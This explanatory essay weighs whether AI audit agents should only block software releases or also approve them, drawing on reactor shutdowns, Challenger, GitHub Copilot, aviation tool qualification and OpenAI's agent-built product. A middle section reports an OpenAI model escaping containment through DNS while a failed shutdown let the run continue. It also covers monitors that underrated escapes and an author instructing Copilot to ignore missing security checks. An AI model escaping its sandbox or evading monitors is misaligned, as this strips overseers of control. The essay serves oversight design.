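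The rule also needs to specify who writes the response. An AI system that fixes review findings could easily write plausible reasons for rejecting them too. The written record would then look complete even though one agent had raised the objection, another had answered it, and no person had considered the risk. Agents could still draft the responses, but a named person should have to read and adopt each one before it counts.

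## The view that automated audit may block but not approve

Supporters of block-only audit think a written response to a finding is too weak a safeguard, because the people who want the release can write the response themselves. They would let the audit agent hold the work until somebody supplies the missing evidence or an authorised person overrides the block. The agent still could not declare the work fit for release, so it could delay a release that people want but not cause one that nobody had approved.

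### Why a wrong delay usually costs less than a missed fault

The main argument for this arrangement is that people can reverse a false block but often not a false pass. When an audit blocks sound work, the team loses time until someone recognises the error and lifts the block. If it passes a real fault, that fault may injure a patient or expose private records before anyone can withdraw the product.

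Suppose blocking a sound change costs D, passing a faulty one costs H, and p is the probability that a change is faulty. Blocking is cheaper on average if p × H > (1 − p) × D, or p > D / (D + H). If a week's delay costs a pump manufacturer $20,000 and a fault would do $10 million of harm, the manufacturer should hold any change with more than about a one in 500 chance of being faulty.

An agent could therefore be useful for blocking changes even if it is much too unreliable to approve them. But at such a low threshold most blocks would probably be false, and engineers might stop taking them seriously. They might also batch their changes to avoid repeated delays, which would make each submission harder to check. For a misspelt label on an internal web page, a delay may do more harm than the fault. An organisation should therefore choose which kinds of finding can block work, and treat the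 rest as advice.

### When the delay itself does harm

The argument fails when the blocked change is an urgent safety fix. Blocking a new version leaves the old one in use, and the old one may be more dangerous.

Suppose a fault in a pump's current software injures one patient every ten days on average. Engineers write a fix, and there is a 1% chance that the fix contains a new fault that would injure five patients before the company could withdraw it. Releasing the fix immediately would cause 0.05 injuries on average, while holding it for a ten-day test would cause one. Even if the test were certain to catch the new fault, it would be worth waiting for only if it took less than half a day.

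A delay can also cause irreversible harm when a medicine is in short supply or an old payment system fails before its replacement is in use. For these cases, an organisation needs an authorised person on call who can override a block within minutes. She could send the fix to a few hospitals first and have the engineers finish the test while it is in use. Someone other than the change's author should decide whether it is urgent, because a team under pressure could describe almost anything as a safety fix.

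### From a finding to a human decision

In the invented pump example, the agent blocked version 4.2 because nobody had tested the new alarm on a low battery. Its finding should identify the requirement, the software version and the missing evidence, so the engineers can challenge the finding if it is wrong. During the block, the engineers can keep working on the new version, and hospitals can keep using the previous one.

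The agent states in its evidence request what would close the finding, in this case a test with no more than five late alarms in 1,000. Because the criteria are fixed in advance, the agent cannot demand more when the results arrive.

The engineers must also report every test they run. Suppose the true rate of late alarms is 0.8%, above the 0.5% that the test allows. The pump still has about a one in five chance of passing a single test, and if the engineers run the test three times, the chance of at least one pass is nearly half. The company should decide beforehand how to combine repeated tests, or the engineers could keep testing until the pump passed by chance.

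The agent then audits the new evidence. If the engineers changed the software to improve the result, it audits that change too, since a repair to the battery code could affect something else. If 998 alarms sound on time, the agent can close the finding and lift the block, but it can't give technical approval as it did in the original example. A qualified engineer judges whether the evidence as a whole meets the requirements, and the safety director decides whether to accept the remaining risk and release the pump. If only 990 alarms sound on time, the block stays in place, and the director must either refuse the release or override the block.

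The engineer's approval has to be a separate step, and the release software should require it. After hundreds of clean audits, a team could easily start treating the absence of a block as approval. The agent would then be approving work in practice, although nobody had decided to let it.

### What a sound override contains

An override should come from a named person other than the author of the change. The author already believes the change works and may have promised it to somebody, so she is badly placed to judge an objection. The person overriding the block should also have the authority to accept a risk as large as the one the change poses.

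The override needs a written reason that addresses the finding. If the finding is that a pump's alarm sounds late, the reason might be that nurses will check these pumps every five minutes, and someone can later find out whether they did. The urgency of the release is not an adequate reason, because it does not explain why a late alarm is tolerable.

An override should cover no more than its reason justifies. If 990 alarms were on time, the safety director might allow version 4.2 in three hospitals, on mains power only, while the engineers repaired the battery software. Her override would cover this one finding, so a new finding about the pump's dose calculations would still block the release.

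The override should also expire, say after 30 days. The company must decide beforehand what will happen on day 31, because switching off pumps that patients are using would be dangerous. Hospitals could return to the previous version, or someone more senior than the original signer could renew the override after seeing new evidence, so that the signer can't extend it indefinitely.

### Who settles a dispute about scope

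Suppose the safety director limited the audit to adult patients, but the agent demands tests for children and the engineers object. The safety director set the scope, so the safety director should settle the dispute. The agent should not settle it, because an agent that could extend its own scope could block any release by requesting one more test. The engineers should not settle it either, because they benefit from a narrow scope.

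If she finds that hospitals do use the adult pump for children, she could extend the scope and make the new test a condition of release, or keep the scope and have the engineers prevent the pump from running at children's doses. If the demand is unreasonable, she can reject it and record why. Until she decides, the agent's demand should remain a recorded concern and not block the release. However, if the agent has evidence of serious danger, it is reasonable to hold the release for a day or so to give her time to examine it.

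Other disputes are about what the scope means. The director included battery power but did not mention a low battery. The agent could reasonably count a low battery as included, and the engineers could reasonably say they thought she meant a charged one. She should settle the question and write her ruling into the scope so that the dispute does not recur with the next version. If she is also responsible for meeting the release date, an independent assessor should make the ruling instead, because she could escape a block by redefining what the audit covers.

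### Automatic shutdown and human restart in nuclear reactors

Nuclear power stations have long combined an automatic stop with a human decision to restart. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) general design criteria require power reactors to have a protection system that acts automatically to prevent foreseeable disturbances from damaging the fuel. If coolant pressure falls too low, for example, the system inserts control rods and stops the chain reaction within seconds, without human approval. IEEE 603, an engineering standard that the NRC's regulations incorporate, requires this action to finish once it has begun. An operator must then act deliberately to return the system to normal.

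Who may authorise a restart depends on what happened. Safety limits protect the physical barriers that prevent a release of radioactivity. If a reactor exceeds one, the company must notify the NRC, investigate the cause, and get the NRC's authorisation before resuming operation. After an ordinary automatic shutdown, the company decides whether to restart under its own procedures.

The NRC tightened its expectations for those procedures after two failures at the Salem plant in New Jersey. On 22 February 1983 the protection system signalled a shutdown, but the circuit breakers that should have carried it out did not open. An operator shut the reactor down by hand at almost the same moment, so the staff did not notice the failure, and they restarted the reactor. Three days later the breakers failed again, and operators stopped the reactor manually after about half a minute. In Generic Letter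 83-28, issued that July, the NRC told companies to describe who reviews a shutdown, who authorises the restart and what criteria they use. Companies also had to say when they would seek an independent assessment, for instance if nobody could identify the cause.

In an emergency, the NRC's regulations let a company depart from its licence conditions if this is immediately necessary to protect the public and no permitted action would obviously do so. At a minimum, a licensed senior operator must approve the departure first. An urgent fix to a pump could follow the same principle.

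Reactor shutdown systems are a good precedent for automatic stops under well-defined conditions, but a weaker one for giving an audit agent wide discretion. A shutdown system compares measurements with limits that engineers have already set, whereas an audit agent also decides what to look for. A shutdown also usually makes a reactor much safer, even though the fuel still needs cooling, but blocking a software fix may leave a hospital less safe.

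### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

For some models in training, OpenAI makes pausing the default response to an alert, but leaves the pause to its staff. As described earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company expects staff to pause the flagged activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

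Stopping in case of doubt is a sensible default because a pause mainly wastes time and computing power, while an escaped model can harm outsiders. But the 30 minutes before a stop begin only with the alert. OpenAI separately aims to issue that alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, so a model could continue for an hour after the first sign of trouble.

The rule applies to reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. On 7 August OpenAI extended the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real goals, which is a weakness of such monitoring. OpenAI's system examines the model's actions and internal activity as well as its written reasoning.

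The escape of 20 September tested these arrangements. The model was supposed to answer a difficult research question offline, but it found that it could reach an outside chatbot through DNS, the service that converts website names into numerical addresses. It first sent the chatbot a simple question about France, then made 18 more requests for help with its task, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

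TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a person began reviewing the alert promptly, but an automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. Either the alert had the highest priority and the staff missed their deadline by about two hours, or it had a lower priority and the system underestimated an escape from a closed environment.

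Either explanation is plausible. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI revised its intervention procedures because of the slow response. OpenAI also found other escapes through DNS that the system had rated less severe than expected. In some cases, the system had treated the agent's failure to get the information it was looking for as a sign that it had not escaped.

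OpenAI treated the restart as a separate decision. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the company's conditions, which were to confirm that it had closed the gap and to carry out further red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. These are closing criteria of a kind, but much vaguer than a count of late alarms. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI set the conditions and judged for itself whether it had met them, whereas a power company that exceeds a reactor's safety limit needs the regulator's permission to restart.

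In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping models. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains that each job receives an identifier linked to an approved safety case. Before a model produces any output, the software that runs it checks whether the job still has permission. A person or a monitoring system can withdraw that permission, and the output stops within 35 seconds. It can take that long because the system stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests. If Control Room itself fails, it refuses all requests until it recovers. The Insider reports that this safeguard was already working for research on frontier models.

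Control Room brings OpenAI closer to the reactor model, since software can now stop a job before anyone has considered the alert. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* reports that the monitoring system may or may not do so, depending on the details and severity of the problem. A faster switch would not have helped with the escapes that the system underrated.

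### Whether a person can override the gate

Control Room checks for permission before each request, but someone must still decide what a human approval can change. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) proposes a gate between an AI agent and the systems it acts on, which human approval alone cannot open. The gate first converts each proposed action into a standard form, so that differently worded requests to deploy the same payment service count as the same action. It then applies the organisation's policies to the action and the current state of the system, and returns permit, defer or deny.

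A deferred action waits for more information, such as a manager's approval. When the manager approves, the gate records the approval as a change in the system's state and evaluates the action again. It handles emergency overrides the same way. The action goes ahead only if the new evaluation returns "permit".

Suppose a company requires a manager's approval for refunds above $1,000 and limits total refunds to $50,000 a day. An agent proposes a refund of $4,000, and the manager approves it an hour later. By then other refunds have brought the day's total to $48,000, so the automated gate blocks the refund. If the manager could override the gate, the company would pay the refund, perhaps without her knowing that the day's total was close to the limit.

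The fresh check catches out-of-date approvals and stops a manager from approving something the company has forbidden. But it also enforces the policy when the policy is wrong. If a company bans all software releases at weekends and a dangerous fault appears on a Saturday, someone has to change the policy before the fix can go out. In effect, whoever writes the policies can override the gate. A hurried policy change is also likely to be a bad override, because it may apply to many other releases and remain in force long after the emergency.

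Faramesh can permit routine actions without involving anyone, so an organisation that wanted block-only audit would need a policy that defers every release to a person. Fatmi's tests, which ran on a single workstation, suggest the gate is fast and consistent. When the gate timed out or someone shut it off, it refused or deferred all 200 test actions. These results don't show whether an organisation's policies would lead to good decisions.

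Fatmi's coverage result is also hard to interpret. He reports that 99.93% of attempts met his standard for coverage in normal operation. By his definition, the other seven in 10,000 ran without valid authorisation, although he attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that he introduced deliberately. In separate tests, no attempt to bypass the gate succeeded.

If OpenAI's monitor pauses a long-running session, the user can review the case and decide whether the model should continue, according to IT Brief New Zealand. The user knows the task but is often the person who wanted it done, so the decision lacks the independence that a sound override needs.

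The two approaches can be combined. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a policy should return a decision together with any obligations, which can include human approval and an audit record. An organisation could use such obligations to check an override. The software would confirm that the person had the authority to sign, that the version matched and that the override had not expired. It would not reconsider whether the risk was worth taking, because that would give a machine the final say over a risk that an authorised person had accepted.

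### How Challenger's managers waived a block

Even a carefully designed override can become routine. The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by William Rogers, found that NASA had formally recognised a problem with the boosters' seals as a reason not to launch.

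After a flight in April 1985, engineers discovered that the main O-ring in a nozzle joint had failed to seal and that gas had also eroded the backup. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, imposed a launch constraint that July. Under NASA's rules, a launch constraint barred launch until engineers had resolved the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight.

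Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, waived the launch constraint for the next six flights and then for Challenger. He was also responsible for having the boosters ready on time. The Rogers Commission found that the shuttle managers above him, Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore, did not know about the constraint or the six earlier waivers when they reviewed Challenger's readiness. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level.

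Marshall and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had analysed the erosion and concluded that the seals had enough margin, so Mulloy had not simply ignored the problem. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that managers largely followed NASA's procedures and gradually came to regard damaged seals as normal. This makes Challenger a more serious problem for block-only audit than rule-breaking would be, because an organisation could complete every field in an override form and still make the same mistake.

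Each safe flight also seemed to support the next waiver, although six successes are weak evidence of safety. If every flight had a 10% chance of disaster, six flights in a row would still have a 53% chance of all being safe. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared this reasoning to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting because the forecast was much colder than on any previous flight. Marshall's managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers then withdrew the recommendation. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, told the commission that they had found themselves trying to prove that the seals would not work. A block with agreed closing criteria would have required those who wanted to launch to show that the seals would work in the cold.

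It is less certain that enforcing the 1985 constraint would have saved Challenger. The constraint arose from a problem with a nozzle joint, while Challenger's leak was in a joint between two segments of the booster. Managers would have had to apply the lesson to both kinds of joint and ground the shuttle while engineers redesigned the seals. After the accident, NASA did not fly another shuttle for 32 months. The disruption from a delay on that scale helps to explain why managers were tempted to waive the constraint.

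The Rogers Commission recommended that NASA adopt a policy for imposing and removing launch constraints, record its flight readiness reviews, have the crew's commander or a representative attend them, and set up a safety office that reported directly to the head of the agency. These remedies would have brought the waivers to the attention of people with less interest in the schedule, including the crew. But they did not prevent a similar failure before the loss of Columbia.

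Software could make some of these remedies harder to neglect. It could count how often people had overridden the same finding, including on earlier versions, and show the total to everyone approving the release. The first renewal could require a more senior signature, and the second could require the agreement of someone outside the project, who could register a formal dissent if the manager went ahead anyway. Each renewal should also require new evidence about the fault itself. In Challenger's case, the second waiver would then have gone to Aldrich in the summer of 1985, several flights before the accident.

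## The view that automated audit may also approve

Under block-only audit, a person still has to approve every change, even a corrected spelling mistake on a help page. A team with hundreds of changes a day may not have enough people for that, and may end up treating an agent's silence as approval. Some organisations instead let agents approve changes openly, in one of two ways. With limited approval, people decide beforehand which changes an agent may approve, and a person approves the rest. With approval by default, agents can approve everything, and a person reviews a change only if somebody sees a reason to.

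### What GitHub's administrators can allow

On 1 September 2026, GitHub released a public preview of an option to count Copilot's approval towards a merge. The option is off by default, and administrators can control it at three levels. An enterprise, typically a whole company, can keep approvals off everywhere or let the organisations within it decide. An organisation can switch them on or off for all its repositories, which hold each project's code, choose particular repositories, or let each repository's administrators decide. Those administrators can also restrict Copilot to certain file paths. For example, a bank could let Copilot approve changes to its user guides but have people approve changes to its payment software.

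In a project that requires one approval, a formal approval from Copilot lets the author merge her change without anyone else reading it, while a favourable opinion still leaves her waiting for a colleague. If the project requires two approvals, one colleague still has to read the change. A team that required only one approval when all its reviewers were people may therefore want to require two.

File paths are a rough guide to risk. A single-line change that stops users from logging in, like the one in Anthropic's example, can be in a settings file that looks unimportant. It is safer to let Copilot approve changes only in the few folders where a mistake would do little harm than to let it approve everything outside a list of excluded folders, because someone may forget to exclude a risky one.

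According to GitHub's documentation, a team can have Copilot review new code automatically after Copilot's earlier approval lapses. Otherwise the change waits until someone asks for another review, which is more sensible than letting it through without one.

The documentation also reveals a weakness. Copilot takes its instructions from the branch under review, which is the author's proposed version of the project, rather than from the version in use. GitHub does this so that authors can test new instructions before merging them. But an author could submit code that lacks security checks and, in the same pull request, instruct Copilot to ignore their absence. That mattered less when a colleague had to approve every change. Administrators can probably close the gap by keeping instruction files off the list of paths that Copilot may approve, if this stops it from approving any pull request that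 contains one.

### How aviation qualifies a tool that replaces a human check

Aircraft manufacturers face a similar problem when they want software to do a check that an engineer would otherwise do. They can follow DO-178C, an industry standard for aircraft software, and DO-330, its companion for software tools. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, accepts both as one way to comply with its rules, but not the only way (*AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, 2017). DO-178C divides software into five levels by the worst effect a fault could have on the aircraft, from level A, the most critical, to level E, for which it sets no objectives.

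A manufacturer must qualify a tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a process the standard requires if nobody verifies the tool's output. *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a group of the standards' users, gives the compiler as an example of a tool that typically needs no qualification. A compiler translates source code into a program that a computer can run, and the manufacturer then tests that program anyway.

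Under DO-178C, qualification has to show that the tool provides "confidence at least equivalent" to that of the process it replaces. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) analyses this phrase for the US aviation regulator. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains that the committee behind the rule thought automated tools potentially more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis and wanted to encourage their use.

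How strict the qualification must be depends on the software's level and on what an error in the tool could do. There are five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the strictest:

| What an error in the tool could do | Level A software | Level B | Level C | Level D |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Put a fault into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss a fault, when the manufacturer also relies on the tool to skip or reduce other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
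| Miss a fault in the one thing that the tool checks | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A program that checks whether code follows the company's coding standard belongs in the bottom row if the manufacturer uses it for nothing else. If the manufacturer also uses the result to justify dropping another check, the program moves up a row. Pothon compares this to removing a filter. DO-178C relies on several filters to catch each error, so removing one requires more confidence in the rest.

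The Forum for Aeronautical Software counts 76 objectives at TQL-1 and only 14 at TQL-5. At TQL-5, the manufacturer does not need to know how the vendor built the tool. Aviation rules are therefore fairly lenient towards a tool that only checks, even on the most critical software, as long as the other checks stay in place. Qualification applies only to a specific aircraft system. It lets the manufacturer use the tool's result as evidence, but the regulator still decides whether to certify the product.

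### What an audit agent would have to show

By the logic of these rules, an audit agent needs no qualification if a person independently checks everything it checks. An agent whose approval lets a team skip human review seems closest to the middle row of the table, because a human reviewer might also have asked whether the design made sense or whether anyone needed the change. An agent that repairs the faults it finds belongs in the top row, since a repair can introduce a new fault. GitHub's Copilot reviewer already has a button for sending a suggested repair to a second Copilot agent to implement.

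The team would first have to define what the agent may approve and which faults it must catch. It would then put known faults into its own code and see whether the agent found them, though how many it would need is a statistical question. Testing in the team's own environment matters because an agent that does well on a vendor's examples may do badly on a 20-year-old program with unusual rules. DO-330 similarly requires the user to install the tool where it will be used, verify it against written requirements and confirm that it meets the project's needs. Holloway and Graydon add that, even at TQL-5, the manufacturer must use only authorised releases of the tool and examine whether its known problems undermine those requirements.

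An authorised release of an agent would have to include the underlying model, its instructions and the other software it can use. Copilot would be hard to reconcile with this requirement because it reads its instructions from the author's branch, so any pull request could alter the qualified tool.

Somebody would also have to accept the residual risk of the approving agent itself. NASA's software handbook calls for a safety case that documents an AI system's hazards, operating conditions and residual risk, and for safety monitoring while the system runs. A team could monitor the agent by having people review a random sample of the changes it approved.

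### Why model updates make this difficult

A qualified tool is supposed to stay the same. EASA's guidance lists a new version of a tool among the changes whose effects a manufacturer should analyse. Under the same guidance, the manufacturer should verify or qualify many older verification tools again after a change to the tool or its environment. This is manageable when a tool changes every few years, but an AI vendor may replace a model several times a year, and a customer who uses it over the internet may not be able to keep the old one. If retesting took two weeks and the vendor changed the model every month, the agent could approve changes only about half the time.

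A better model still needs a new test. Suppose the old model found 90 of 100 planted faults and the new one finds 95. The team might have written fixed checks for the ten that the old model missed. If the old model caught the five that the new one misses, those checks don't cover them, and the team now lets through faults that it used to stop.

A language model can also give different answers to the same question. Manufacturers who qualify a tool may have to explain how they ensure that it is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020) includes this explanation even for the least demanding qualification level. A team could run the agent several times on each change and count any objection as a refusal, which would make accidental approvals rarer but wouldn't make the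 agent deterministic.

In *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, a conference talk, Seres (2025) said that qualifying large language models under DO-330 was "currently not feasible". He recommended labelling everything AI produces and recording whether a person has reviewed it. His company sells software for managing this kind of work, and models have improved a lot since the talk. But a more capable model can still change without notice, so progress alone will not remove the main obstacle. According to The Air Current, the first version of a new aviation standard for machine learning will cover only frozen models, which no longer change after training.

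A team outside aviation can learn from DO-330 to decide in advance what happens when the agent's model changes. The simplest rule is that the agent can only advise, not approve, until it passes the team's tests again. The team doesn't need to meet the standard itself, and an agent that approves changes to user guides hardly needs 14 formal objectives.

### Sorting actions by severity and reversibility

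GitHub's administrators limit approval by file location. Another method is to limit it by how much harm an action could do and whether anyone could undo it. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for security teams at financial firms, where one analyst's request can set off actions that bind the whole company.

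The scheme has three tiers. In the first, an agent acts alone on reversible tasks such as looking up a suspicious web address or summarising an alert. In the second, an analyst must countersign actions of medium impact, reversible steps to contain an attack, and drafts of notices to a regulator. The third tier covers actions that are severe or hard to reverse, affect customers, or create legal obligations. These need explicit approval from a named person and a recorded justification, much like a sound override.

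In one of their examples, an agent examines an email in which someone, probably impersonating a client, requests a €184,000 transfer. The agent rates the severity as medium and its confidence as 0.71, and recommends holding the payment and drafting an incident notice. Both steps are reversible, so the case goes to the second tier and waits for an analyst.

However, some actions are reversible only for a limited time. If the email is genuine and the client needs the money to complete a house purchase that afternoon, releasing the payment the next morning does not undo the harm. A company that used the scheme would have to specify how long each action stays reversible and for whom.

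The scheme's main weakness is that the agent assigns the tiers, so it has the same influence as an engineer who grades a weapon's risks. The same remedy could apply, and a person or a fixed rule would confirm any move to a looser tier. Fatouros and colleagues do make the agent record its reasons for each tier, so an investigator could find a mistake afterwards. They also require review before the system stores anything that will influence its later reasoning, and an operator must approve any extension that needs new powers.

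The scheme is a proposal, and Fatouros and colleagues have not yet run their planned tests. One would compare the agent's choice of tier with the correct answers and require a macro-F1 score of at least 0.9. Macro-F1 averages how well the agent identifies each tier, so good performance on one tier can hide bad performance on another. Suppose the test contains 100 actions from each tier, and the agent sorts them all correctly except for 25 of the most severe, which it puts in the tier where it can act alone. It would score about 0.92 and pass, even though it would carry out a quarter of the most severe actions without asking anyone. A separate limit on that mistake would be a better test.

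### The case for limited approval

Limited approval by an agent gives human reviewers more time for the changes that matter most. A reviewer with three hours a day and 60 changes to approve has three minutes for each. If an agent takes the 45 most routine ones, she has 12 minutes for each of the remaining 15. It may be worth letting the agent sometimes pass a broken link in a user guide so that she can check the payment software more carefully.

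Letting the agent approve code explicitly is also more honest than treating a lack of objections as approval. Unlike silence, an explicit approval can record which version of the agent approved which version of the code, and an administrator can withdraw the agent's power to approve if the results are bad.

But small changes can add up, as small risks do in medical devices. An agent might approve 200 changes to a website's wording that are each harmless but together hide the instructions for cancelling a subscription. A person should therefore review the whole product from time to time, even if no single change needs human approval.

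### OpenAI's experiment with approval by default

OpenAI has tried the less restrictive version. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team there built an internal product in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote every line. The project began in late August 2025, and five months later it had about a million lines of code and roughly 1,500 merged pull requests. Three engineers directed the agents at first, and the team later grew to seven. Hundreds of OpenAI employees and some outside testers have used the product. Lopopolo estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand.

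An engineer describes a task, and Codex writes the code and opens a pull request. Codex then reviews its own work, requests specific reviews from other agents, responds to their comments and repeats this until all the agent reviewers raise no more issues. People "may review pull requests, but aren't required to", and the agents often merge their own changes. Few checks can block a merge. When a test fails intermittently, the team often reruns it later instead of holding up the work indefinitely.

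As well as reading one another's code, the agents test the running product. Codex can start a separate copy of the product for each change, reproduce a reported bug, record a video of it, write a repair and record a second video showing that the repair works. It can also measure performance, so if an engineer asks for a service that starts in under 800 milliseconds, the agent can test whether it does. Fixed checks, which Codex also wrote, enforce the program's structure, such as which parts may depend on which others, and their error messages include repair instructions.

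People still choose what to build, turn users' comments into criteria for acceptable work, and check the results. When an agent struggles, people work out which tool, rule or document it lacks and have Codex add it. In effect, they set the scope and the requirements and leave the findings and the technical approval to agents. An agent is supposed to call in a person when a task requires judgement, but the agent decides when that is. Under limited approval, by contrast, a change outside the agent's powers goes to a person whether or not the agent sees a problem.

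### The case for approval by default

Lopopolo argues that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive" when agents produce far more than people can read. At 500 lines an hour, reading a million lines once would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of one engineer's time. The three engineers who started the project would have had about 15 months of combined working time over this period, so careful reading would have left them little time for anything else.

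As with blocking, the answer depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose the delay from human review costs an average of $50 per change, and a fault that reaches an internal product costs $500 to repair. Even if the reviewer caught every fault, review would be worthwhile only if more than one change in ten was faulty. For a pump fault that would do $10 million of harm, the threshold would be one change in 200,000. Lopopolo accepts that merging with so few checks would be irresponsible where the volume of work is low, but the harm a fault could do seems at least as important as volume.

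The better argument is that a rule can cover more changes than a review. A human reviewer who dislikes clumsy code improves one pull request, but if the team turns her objection into a fixed check, it applies to every later change, including the ones nobody reads. OpenAI's team learned this after Codex copied both good and bad patterns from the existing code and engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They then wrote down their principles and had agents search for violations and propose repairs. People can review most of these repairs in under a minute, after which the repairs merge automatically.

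### What the experiment leaves open

In her commentary *Harness Engineering*, Böckeler (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, points out that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. She also finds that its safeguards concentrate on keeping the code tidy and easy to maintain, and she finds no account of how the team verifies that the product does what it should. That last criticism seems slightly harsh, since the agents run the product and test their repairs. But Lopopolo gives no figures for how many faults reached users, how many changes the team had to undo, or how often a person found something the agents had missed. The experiment shows that agents can approve one another's work on a large scale and produce something people use, but not how good their approvals are.

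Requiring a change to satisfy every reviewer is also a weaker condition than it sounds. Suppose a single agent reviews a change and misses a certain fault one time in five. Whenever it reports the fault, the author attempts a repair but never fully removes it. If each review is independent of the last, the chance that the fault gets through within five rounds is about two in three. A faulty pump can pass inspection the same way if engineers repeat a failed test until it passes. A team could limit this risk by requiring each new review to check all the earlier objections, and by calling in a person after a set number of rounds.

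Codex writes both the product and the tests, so the tests may be weak too. Seres gives the example of an AI-written test for a temperature sensor. The test gets its expected answer by running the code it is supposed to check, so it can never fail. An agent that saw only that the tests passed might confidently approve the change.

Lopopolo warns against assuming that the approach would work elsewhere without a similar investment, and says the team doesn't know how the structure of such a program will hold up over several years. The project also had two advantages that a bank with 30 years of old software lacks. It started with no old code, and many of its users worked in the same company as the people who could repair it.

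### When approval turns into release

Many teams' systems automatically release a change to users within minutes of merging it. An agent that can approve and merge a change can then also release it, without anyone accepting the remaining risk of that particular change. At most, the person who set up the system accepted the risk of every future change in advance, perhaps years before an agent could approve anything.

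This objection applies to both versions of automated approval. A company might let Copilot approve changes to a folder of settings because a colleague always reviews them before they take effect. If another team later makes deployment automatic, the changes will take effect without that review, even though the approval rules have not changed.

Supporters can reply that merging and releasing can be separate steps. A team can merge code that stays switched off until a named person turns it on, or collect a week's changes and have someone decide whether to release them. In the original pump example, the agent gave technical approval to version 4.2, but the safety director still accepted the risk and chose the date. Automated approval can save her engineers a lot of work while leaving both decisions to her.

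GitHub already separates some of these steps. When its coding agent proposes a change, a person must by default approve automated workflows, such as tests, before they run. These workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets, so a bad change could do harm before anyone merges it. But GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced in March that administrators could remove this step, because it slows feedback on the agent's work. Other teams will feel the same pressure to remove a human release decision that seems to add only delay.

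The decision to release can also cover too many changes for one person to judge well. OpenAI's 1,500 pull requests over five months amount to about 70 a week, so a person who ordered weekly releases of a similar product could not examine each change. She could still ask which changes affected personal data or payments, release the new version to 1% of users first, and make sure that the team could restore the old one. She would also need to know which harms restoring the old version would not undo, such as deleted records or a leaked password.

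Lopopolo does not say who orders a release in OpenAI's experiment, but he lists release tooling among what the agents write. If agents can also approve changes to that tooling, one of them could remove any step that requires a person while tidying up the code, and the other agents might notice only that releases are faster. A team that wants a person to order each release would have to require human approval for changes to those files and to the settings that determine what agents may approve.

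## Whether automated auditors are accurate and independent enough

The case for letting an agent approve changes depends on how often it is wrong and whether a second auditor would catch its mistakes.

### What one error rate means for blocks and approvals

In a hypothetical example, a team submits 1,000 changes, 20 of which contain a serious fault. The auditor catches 90% of the faulty changes and wrongly blocks 5% of the sound ones. It therefore blocks 18 faulty changes and 49 sound ones, 67 in all. It passes the other 933, two of which are faulty.

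Only 27% of the blocks are right, because there are 49 sound changes for every faulty one, so even a low rate of false blocks produces enough to outnumber the correct ones. The team may still find the blocks worth reviewing. If an engineer needs half an hour to examine each one, finding 18 serious faults takes about 34 hours, or just under two hours per fault.

Of the changes that pass the audit, 99.8% are sound, compared with 98% of all changes before it. About one passed change in 467 still has a serious fault, and that rate is what matters for approval. If human review costs $50 per change and would catch all the remaining faults, it is worth adding whenever a fault would cost more than about $23,000. An agent with these error rates could reasonably approve changes to an internal website, but not to an infusion pump.

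If the code were worse, with 200 of the 1,000 changes faulty, 82% of the same auditor's blocks would be right, but one in 39 of the changes it approved would have a serious fault. A team therefore can't use a vendor's accuracy figures to work out how safe the auditor's approvals will be unless it also knows how often its own changes are faulty.

### How many known faults AI reviewers find

Recent measurements suggest that a 90% detection rate is optimistic. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected bugs that people had found and fixed in 98 open-source projects. They gave AI reviewers the changes that had introduced the bugs, without telling them that the changes contained any. The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its five top-ranked comments 71.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47.7% about five months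 earlier.

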